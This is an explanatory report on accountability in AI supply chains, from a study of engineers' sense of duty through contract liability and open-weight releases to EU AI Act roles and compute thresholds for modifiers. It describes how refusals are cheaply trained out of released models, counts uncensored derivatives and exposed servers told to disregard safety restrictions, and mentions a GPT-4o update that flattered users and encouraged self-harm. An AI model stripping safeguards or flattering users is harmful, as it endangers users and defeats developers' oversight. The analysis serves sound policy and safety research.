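Companies might still take responsibility for what happens further along the chain if their engineers saw it as part of the job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment and referrals. The interviewees came from four continents and included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals. All but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

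The interviewees acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the uses of their part as outside their work. One interviewee compared the situation to that of a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, thought that dealing with biased output was up to the client who deployed the system.

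People nearer the finished product felt they had more control because they could picture its users, but they also passed responsibility on. The technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users. Growth put more distance between developers and users, and several interviewees said they knew their current customers but could not keep track of thousands. Some teams gave ethics paperwork to contractors, and one man said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI.

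There were exceptions. One team removed parts of a toolkit that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Another interviewee watched footage of garment workers working shifts of about fifteen hours and realised that the client's "object tracking" project would monitor them. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client withdrew.

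Widder and Nafus did only 27 interviews, too few to show how common these attitudes are, and did them before ChatGPT made large hosted models familiar. The interviewees described their own sense of duty, not their employers' legal position. But the study suggests that information stops moving along a chain, even when no contract forbids sharing it, partly because engineers who regard later uses as somebody else's concern are unlikely to ask about them.

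### Competing meanings of "operator"

Calling one of these companies the operator would not settle who is responsible, because the word has several meanings in AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses it for businesses and individuals that build on Claude through the API. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their own platforms. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, calls the same kind of customer a "developer". OpenAI also used the name Operator for a web-browsing agent it released in 2025.

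The table applies four definitions to the pharmacy assistant.

| Source of the definition | Who the operator is | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability treaties | The party that a public authority designates or recognises | Nobody, since no authority has designated one |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whoever builds on the model through the API | The software firm |
| California's 2025 law on companion chatbots | Whoever makes such a chatbot available to users in the state | Nobody, since the law leaves out customer-service bots |
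| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some others | Probably all three companies |

Other names for these roles also have conflicting definitions. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose, and "user" for a business, such as a bank, that then puts it to work. They note that the AI Act calls this second business the "deployer". If a contract assigns a duty to "the deployer", one reader could therefore think the duty falls on the software firm and another that it falls on the pharmacy chain.

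The nuclear treaties use the word "operator" to assign liability, whereas Anthropic uses it to describe a customer's role in relation to Claude. That definition may well identify the company best placed to control the product, but Anthropic wrote it, and no public authority checked whether the customer had the knowledge or money to bear the responsibility.

### What the contract shifts

Contracts assign some of the responsibility before any harm occurs. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) found that providers of hosted AI generally gave smaller customers a standard contract to accept or reject. The providers reserved the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaimed responsibility for what happened through its use. Software companies had been doing something similar for decades. In 1996 Nissenbaum called this "ownership without liability", because the seller kept ownership of the program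 through a licence but disclaimed liability for its defects.

The two kinds of contract clause that matter most are limitations of liability and indemnities. A limitation of liability caps what one company can recover from the other. If the software firm pays the developer $40,000 a year and the contract caps claims at one year's fees, the firm would have to cover at least $860,000 of a $900,000 award to the injured customer. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the firm has promised to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the firm's product, the customer could win a lawsuit against the developer, and the developer could then recover the money from the firm.

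The result resembles nuclear channelling, since one company bears the cost no matter who was at fault. But here the supplier wrote the terms, and the company that bears the cost may have neither the insurance nor the money to cover it.

Some indemnities protect the customer instead. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements, provided the customers had used the built-in filters. This gave customers a reason to leave the filters on. The promise was limited to copyright claims, so it would not have helped a customer facing a claim over a patient's bleeding.

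A contract between two companies cannot by itself take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it, and the labels it gives the companies do not always bind a regulator. European data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers tended to describe themselves in contracts as "processors", which have fewer duties, even where they used customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court has consistently judged by the facts rather than by such descriptions, but somebody has to bring a case or open an investigation first.

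A small deployer cannot easily judge the risk it accepts when it signs a contract with the developer. It can read the developer's documentation and test the model from outside, but it usually cannot examine the training data or the full test results, and it has little bargaining power to ask for more. An update to the model can also make the deployer's tests out of date, and the deployer may not notice.

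### Should the deployer or the developer answer first?

The argument for holding the deployer primarily accountable is that it knows the setting. The software firm chose to build a medicines assistant, wrote the instructions and decided that no pharmacist would check the answers. The pharmacy chain chose to offer the assistant to patients. In many trades, a regulator already supervises the business that deals with the public, and the injured person knows its name. Reed and colleagues would keep a regulated business, such as a bank, primarily responsible when it uses autonomous AI, but would also give its suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft funds the project behind their paper and sells hosted AI itself, although giving duties to suppliers is not the outcome that would suit such a company best.

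The strongest objection is that this can make a deployer answer for things it cannot know or change. Cobbe and colleagues raised this objection to the draft EU AI Act, under which a customer that put a model to a new use could have become responsible for meeting the rules on training and testing, although it had done neither. They feared that such customers would only pretend to comply. Thompson's test of negligence is a partial answer. The software firm could not inspect the model's training, which may excuse it for the flaw in the model. But it could have declined to answer questions about dangerous drug combinations without a pharmacist, so it can still be blamed for relying on the model to answer them.

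One argument for holding the developer responsible first is that a single defect in its model may affect thousands of products. If the model drops warnings whenever it has to be brief, every deployer inherits the fault, and only the developer can fix the model for all of them. Large developers are also few, easy to find and richer than most of their customers. Cooper and colleagues note that the party held accountable need not be the one directly at fault, and may be the one able to pay or to explain what happened.

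However, a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. If it had to pay for the harm done by every careless product, it might ban use of the model in whole fields such as medicine, even where it would have helped people, or raise prices for careful and careless customers alike. Deployers would also have less reason to take care. Asking customers about their plans could reduce the uncertainty, but the developer would still depend on their answers and would not see the leaflet that the pharmacies uploaded.

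The deployer-first argument is stronger on whom the patient should approach, while the developer-first argument is stronger on who should fix a fault in the model. They are compatible if the deployer is liable to the patient and can then recover its losses from the developer when a fault in the model caused the harm. To recover them, the deployer needs enough information to show where the fault lay and a contract that does not cap its claim at a trivial sum. A small software firm on standard terms may have neither. It is also unclear who is responsible under this arrangement when the model's tendencies and the firm's instructions together cause the harm.

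### What the hosting developer can still do

However the law divides responsibility, the developer that hosts copy A keeps several practical powers over it. It can refuse a customer an account before anything goes wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that providers typically made few or no checks on who their customers were or what they intended, and suggested "know your customer" rules like those in banking. Under such rules, the developer would have to ask what the software firm was building. If the firm said it was building a medicines assistant, the developer would have a reason to pass on what it knew about missing warnings.

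The developer can also monitor use. A stream of questions about drug doses from one account would reveal the assistant's purpose even if the firm never stated it. Cobbe and colleagues caution that such monitoring lets a developer see only a step or two along the chain. The developer might see the question about warfarin without knowing that a patient asked it or what the patient did next. Closer monitoring would also mean collecting more medical details about people who never chose to deal with the developer.

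A developer can update a hosted model for every product built on it without waiting for each deployer to install anything, whereas an airworthiness directive depends on each airline to carry out the work. But the update may change behaviour that a deployer had tested and relied on, so it helps if the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running for a while.

Finally, the developer can suspend a customer or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models after a government order in June 2026. Withdrawing a model stops its useful answers as well as its harmful ones, and deployers have to find a replacement.

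The developer has to learn that something went wrong before it can use any of these powers well. An aircraft manufacturer hears about many defects from airlines, but the patient in this case will probably complain to the pharmacy, which may tell the software firm, which may tell the developer. If the pharmacy or the software firm settles the complaint without passing it on, the developer may go on supplying the same model to every other medicines assistant.

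## What control does a developer lose when it publishes a model's weights?

A developer's powers over a model it hosts depend on every request passing through its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of those powers over any copies that other people run.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b for download. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not reverse this release in the same way, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

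Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the "proliferation problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that general-purpose models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety are hard to regulate, partly because they can spread rapidly, which lets people get around the safeguards. It also proposed a safety standard under which a developer that learns something significant about its model's capabilities after release should repeat its risk assessment and update the safeguards. A developer that has published its weights can still repeat the assessment, but it cannot update the safeguards on copies that other people hold.

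### What becomes of each power

A developer that hosts its model can accept or refuse each customer, but when it publishes the weights, it makes a single decision for everyone. A repository can require people to identify themselves before they download the weights, but anyone who passes the check can give the file to someone who would have failed it.

The developer can delay a full release. Casper and colleagues describe staged releases, in which a small group tries the model first and the developer watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The developer can also split the model, giving users some of the weights and keeping the rest on its servers, so that the model cannot run without its cooperation. But sending data back and forth slows the model's answers, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could instead tie the model to specially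 secured hardware, but few people have it. Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as steps toward a full release, since a model that still depends on its developer is not really open-weight.

A developer cannot monitor how its model is used on somebody else's machine, although it can still examine the variants that people upload. Researchers are developing ways to recognise a released model, either by building an identifying mark into the weights or by comparing two sets of weights to work out whether one descends from the other. These techniques could help an investigator who has already found a suspicious copy, but they cannot locate unknown copies.

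The developer can publish a corrected version of the model, but each holder decides whether to install it. The cloud company that runs copy B may well install it, since its customers expect current software. The small firm that fine-tuned copy C would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version and retest its product, so it may delay. The owner of copy D has no reason to install it.

A developer that hosts its model can suspend a customer's account, which stops access at once. If someone has downloaded the model, the developer has no account to close. It can announce that the person has broken the licence and lost the right to use the model, but the model will keep working.

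The developer also cannot recall the weights. The first International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote in *Deep Ignorance*, stated that after publication there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Casper and colleagues accept that taking a model down can still make it much less accessible, and a casual user may give up if the model is missing from its usual download page.

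A developer that has published a model's weights can still report incidents to the authorities, but only if it learns of them. A developer that hosts its model can search its own records for the account, the time and the requests involved. Once the weights are published, the developer depends on reports from outsiders, who may not be able to tell which model wrote a fraudulent email, for example. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that anyone who holds the weights can disable any watermark (a hidden signal in the output that identifies its source) and that the developer has no record of the activity. A duty to report incidents would therefore produce far fewer reports about open-weight models than about hosted ones, even if both caused the same amount of harm.

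Other people gain some of the control the developer gives up. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the best then available without asking the company's permission. A business can keep confidential data on its own machines and avoid the sudden changes and withdrawals that providers of hosted models reserve the right to make. The developer cannot switch off copy C, which is a problem if the copy is dangerous but protects the small firm whose product depends on it.

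### How copy D reaches its owner

Suppose the developer uploads its weights to a repository. A stranger downloads them, trains the model to stop refusing requests and uploads the result under a pseudonym. Someone else compresses this version to fit on an ordinary computer and publishes the smaller file from another account. The owner of copy D finds that file through a search, downloads it and runs it with the internet disconnected.

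The owner of copy D has no contract with the developer, whereas each company in the pharmacy case had one with its neighbour. The owner has not paid the developer or opened an account, and may never have seen its terms. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it does not know whom to warn. If the owner harms somebody, the developer has no customer record to give the police, though they may find the owner through other evidence.

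Removing a model's refusals is quick and cheap. Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Hedlin (2026), citing the Financial Times in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often remove refusals easily. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to make one, because somebody else has already published one.

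SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of privately run models, describes published weights as software that people copy, retrain and build into systems "the releasing lab will never observe". These systems include Copy D and any copy its owner gives to a friend.

### How many models have lost their safeguards?

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 for each original. The people who removed the safeguards generally weren't the ones who compressed the models. At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals and at least 1,011 had repackaged them, but only 24% of the producers did both. It is therefore common for one stranger to remove a model's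 refusals and another to compress the file, as happened with copy D.

Repackaging makes the models harder to remove, because compressed copies remain under other accounts and on other sites if a repository deletes the original. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, along with the 936 copies it had published, but 10a Labs reports that those models persist elsewhere. Closing a few large accounts would affect more of the supply than closing the same number of small ones, but it would not affect files that people had already downloaded.

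The supply has grown as the work has become easier. People published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. The most popular models for this purpose have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers.

People may have good reasons to use a model that doesn't refuse requests. A security tester may want one that will write attack code, and a novelist may be tired of refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to such models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The researchers classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud or something similar, and the rest as ambiguous.

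These figures are approximate. An AI model sorted the search results, and 10a Labs did not check the sorting against human judgement or measure its error rate. The researchers also counted entries on the site, and two entries may hold the same weights. They did not search Chinese repositories or private collections, so the real total could be much higher.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. They had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each. The site had flagged only 16.5% of them for breaking its content policy, with a notice that the model was not suitable for all audiences. The two studies searched in different ways, so the difference between their totals is not evidence of a trend. Both found thousands of such models that were easy to obtain.

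Neither count measures harm to victims. The evidence is better for one kind of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Some modifiers work openly. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026), Wright reports on a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that advertises AI that does not refuse. At the end of August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published the model's weights only that month. Removing the safeguards took control away from Z.ai, but the start-up has a name, a website and a place of business, so a regulator could find it far more easily than the owner of copy D.

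### What happens to the licence

When a developer publishes weights, it usually attaches a licence setting out what others may do with them. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids uses such as producing pornography, and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Other licences forbid commercial use. In principle, these terms let a developer keep some control over what strangers do with its model.

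In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the public descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face to draw family trees. The original model is the root of each tree, and the fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions are its branches. One tree began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contained 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them came directly from the original. The other 128 came from it through at least one intermediate model, so somebody tracing a fault in one of them would have to examine the intermediate models as well as IBM's original.

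The researchers compared each model's description with those of its relatives. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more in common with each other than either had with the parent. Random changes would have made the two differ more from each other than from the parent, so many modifiers evidently make similar changes. In 23% of cases, the derivative was listed under a different type of task from its parent, which suggests how hard it is for a developer to predict what others will do with its model.

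Derivatives also had a different licence from their parent model in about 15% of some 320,000 pairs, usually a more permissive one. Those that dropped the Gemma licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that contain none of Google's restrictions on use. Models with a ban on commercial use often had descendants without one.

A modifier who relabels a model in this way may breach the original licence, but the next person to download it sees only the new label and may honestly believe that anything is allowed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than people's fear of legal action. Their data come from what uploaders wrote, so some of the changes may be mistakes. The researchers did not investigate whether any developer had complained.

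A developer would seldom go to court over a breach of its licence. It cannot detect a breach on a private computer. If it does find one, it has to identify the person behind an account name, who may live in another country and have no money. Because it gave the model away, it may struggle to show what the breach cost it. It also published the weights so that people would build on them, and suing hobbyists would discourage that. A licence has more force against the firm behind copy C, which has customers, assets and a reputation to protect.

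More than 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. These let people modify and republish a model for almost any purpose, so removing its refusals would generally not breach the licence, and the developer would have nothing to enforce.

Derivatives of a model tend to come with less information as well as fewer restrictions. This information is usually in a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what its weaknesses are. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing words that indicate automatic generation. A short card can be adequate if the parent's is thorough and easy to find. But if a modifier has accidentally weakened a model's refusals, an automatically generated card is unlikely to include that change.

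### Servers that nobody supervises

Researchers usually cannot count the people who run models at home, but some of these people set up their computers so that strangers can reach the model over the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, to find such computers by searching for a popular free program that runs open-weight models. The program normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the network.

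Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. They saw 36% of them only once, and a stable core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the machines advertised a model that could use tools, so it could run code or operate other software as well as write text. At least 201 had standing instructions for the model to disregard safety restrictions. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read these instructions on only some machines.

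About a third of the machines were on the networks of large cloud companies, and another third were on home and telecommunications networks. A cloud company can switch off a machine that somebody is abusing, but nobody supervises a model on a home connection in the same way. The researchers could not classify the network for between 16% and 19% of the machines, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous, but the true share may well be larger, because knowing that a machine uses a home broadband connection does not reveal whose home it is in.

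On these open machines, the user and the host can also be different people. A stranger can use a model on somebody else's computer, perhaps to write thousands of fraudulent messages, while the owner unknowingly pays for the electricity. The owner could turn the machine off, but the stranger decides what the model does. An investigator who traced the messages would find the owner's address, and the owner might have no record of who had connected.

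SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion". Responsibility for running the models is scattered across thousands of homes and offices, but most of the machines use models from the same few developers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common families by every measure the researchers tried. The decisions these developers make before release therefore affect most of the machines, but the developers cannot supervise the results.

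The survey counted only machines that ran one particular program and were reachable from outside. It would not include Copy D, because its owner keeps the computer offline. Some of the machines it counted probably belong to people who were experimenting and forgot to close the connection. The figure of 175,108 shows that unsupervised use is widespread, but it does not measure how many people run models privately or how many of them do harm.

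### Can safeguards be made to last?

A developer that cannot supervise a model after release could try to build in safeguards that still work after other people modify it. Ordinary refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so further training can bring the old behaviour back. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

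Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards harder to train away. In some versions, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights until the attack becomes less effective. In others, the developer disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that the model produces nothing useful about them. Researchers measure the result by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the safeguards withstand. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples.

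The results so far are poor. According to Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps in independent tests. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The methods are also hard to compare because, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes, researchers have proposed dozens of them but tested them against different attacks and with different measures. *TamperBench* offers a common set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. A shared test will make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though it cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

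O'Brien and colleagues had more success by removing dangerous material from the training data. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used a public set of exam questions as a harmless stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a list, such as the names of techniques used on pathogens. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check. A small AI model then sorted the rest into documents to keep and documents to discard. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second check and discarded every document flagged by the word list, between 8% and 10% of the total.

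They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the exam, and were not noticeably worse in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

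Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been kept out of their training data. This matters for copy C, whose makers wanted a better product and did not intend to weaken its safeguards.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example in a scientific paper or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding a safeguard after training, but none of their defences withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge, such as virology, but not for general behaviour, because a model needs no specialised facts to insult people or agree to a harmful request. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders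 need much of the same knowledge, so a filter that hindered attackers would probably hinder defenders too.

It is also unclear how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which many people could afford to rent, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that obtaining good training material would be harder. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 creating the harmless stand-in and its exam. But O'Brien and colleagues say they do not know how far this would hold back a real attacker. Their models were also small and less capable than others of the same size, and they had not been trained to follow instructions as a chatbot does, so the results may not carry over to the most powerful models.

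OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data by roughly halving the amount it used from several biological datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well in biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins". One possible reason for the difference is that O'Brien and colleagues discarded nearly everything their word list caught, while OpenAI kept about half of the material in the datasets it reduced. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, and complain that developers publish too little about theirs for a precise comparison.

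OpenAI could not rely on the safeguards, so it also tested what would happen without them. Most developers report how often the released version of a model refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about an altered version. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse almost nothing, which did not reduce its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two fields in which OpenAI feared severe harm.

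They compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On the company's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. The two were about equal on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation. The altered model was generally slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models. According to OpenAI, its internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model had not reached the "High" level in either field. This helped persuade the company to publish the weights.

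The test measures something more useful than a count of refusals does, and as of March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release. But Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging a product it wanted to publish. And comparing new models with existing open ones loosens the standard with every release. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase could become large without any model failing the test.

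The verdict also dates from August 2025, while the weights will remain available as training methods improve. Hedlin, who wants the United States to publish more open-weight models and make them safer, cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in cyber ability. A developer that repeats OpenAI's test on a newer model may therefore get a worse result. It can withhold the weights if it runs the test before release. But if somebody finds a more effective way to alter the model a year later, the developer can warn people but cannot take the model back.

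## Who carries the duties under European Union law?

A developer that cannot take its weights back may still have legal duties that began when it released them. In the European Union these come mainly from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act uses the word "operator" only as a collective name for six kinds of party. It divides responsibility among them, whereas the nuclear treaties place it all on one party. Each party's duties depend on its role, on whether it supplies a model or a finished product, and on the level of risk the Act assigns to the result.

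### Six roles and two kinds of product

The Act separates AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Lawmakers originally designed the Act around systems. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the drafting. These models can do many tasks and go into many products.

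The table paraphrases the current definitions from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Role | Who fills it | Does it cover a model on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for payment | Yes |
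| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | No |
| Importer | A party in the EU that puts a system on the market under the name of somebody outside the EU | No |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU | No |
| Authorised representative | A party in the EU that has agreed in writing to carry out a provider's duties | Yes |
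| Product manufacturer | A manufacturer that sells a system together with its own product, under its own name | No |

Hugging Face distributes models in the ordinary sense of the word, but under the Act a "distributor" supplies AI systems, and a file of weights is not a system. A site that merely stores the file therefore does not appear to be a distributor. It is not the provider either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository, and name the developer as the provider.

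A provider can be based anywhere, as long as it puts the model on the EU market. Putting a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. A foreign developer can avoid the role by clearly excluding the EU from its release. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

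In the pharmacy case, the developer is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of the medicines assistant, which is a system, and the pharmacy chain is its deployer. If the chain had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, the chain would be the assistant's provider instead, even without writing any of the software.

### How a party changes role

Article 25 of the Act can move the provider's duties for a "high-risk" system to another party. High-risk systems include those that score exams, sort job applications or assess people for credit. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that buys a general office chatbot and sets it to rank job applicants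 would take on the provider's duties.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for when it assessed the system, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's purpose. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, sees Article 25 as based on the principle that accountability follows control. Aviation's supplemental type certificates follow the same principle. The original provider of an AI system generally still has to give the new provider the information and help it needs.

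However, Article 25 does little about models without safeguards, because someone who trains the refusals out of a general-purpose model and publishes the weights may not have modified a high-risk system, or any AI system at all.

The definition of "deployer" also leaves out anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2 repeats the exclusion. Fabiano reads "under its authority" in that definition as the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system. The owner of a home computer plainly has this power, but is exempt when the use is personal. Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. These duties are reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but they would make little sense for somebody planning a holiday with a chatbot, and enforcing them would mean inspecting private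 computers.

The boundary between personal and professional use is not always clear. Fabiano mentions freelancers and small business owners as difficult cases. Someone who made a living from AI-written fraud would find it hard to claim the use was non-professional, so the exclusion might not protect them, but the authorities would have little need for the AI Act to prosecute fraud.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

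The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, accept that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify how large the modification has to be. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

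Because this is hard to judge, the European Commission offers an "indicative criterion" based on computing effort. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For many large language models, the guidelines accept this estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

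Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same formula and number of weights apply to fine-tuning, so the modifier would have to train on a third as much data as the developer did to reach the threshold. The table compares this with more realistic amounts of data.

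| Training of the 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Three times the threshold |
| Smallest modification that reaches the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | All of it |
| Hostile training on as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used | 300 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | About 1/17,000 |
| Typical small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/500,000 |

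The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training OpenAI's larger open-weight model took 2.1 million chip-hours. If the chips averaged half their top speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier would need about 700,000 chip-hours to reach a third of that total, or about ten years on the eight-chip server that can fine-tune this model.

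If a modifier does not know how much computation the developer used and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. For the 70-billion-weight model, the second figure is about 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold, so a modifier who cannot estimate the developer's computation faces a stricter rule. The small fine-tuning job would still be below this lower threshold by a factor of about 8,000.

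The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the ordinary threshold for modifiers at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The final threshold is 700 times higher for the model in this example. The draft also had a computing threshold for a provider's later changes to its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the final threshold applies only to downstream parties, and that anything the original provider does to its model is part of the same model's life cycle.

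The European Commission expects few modifiers to exceed the threshold for now and describes it as forward-looking. It based the threshold on computing effort because companies can estimate that easily, but it acknowledges that computing effort is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Modifiers that exceed the threshold have limited duties in most cases. They must document their own changes and the data they added, but not the whole model.

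### Does removing safeguards count?

A threshold of a third of the original computation is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but not to how much more dangerous it has become, because removing refusals takes so little computation. Some methods edit the weights directly, with hardly any training. Compressing a model also takes almost no training.

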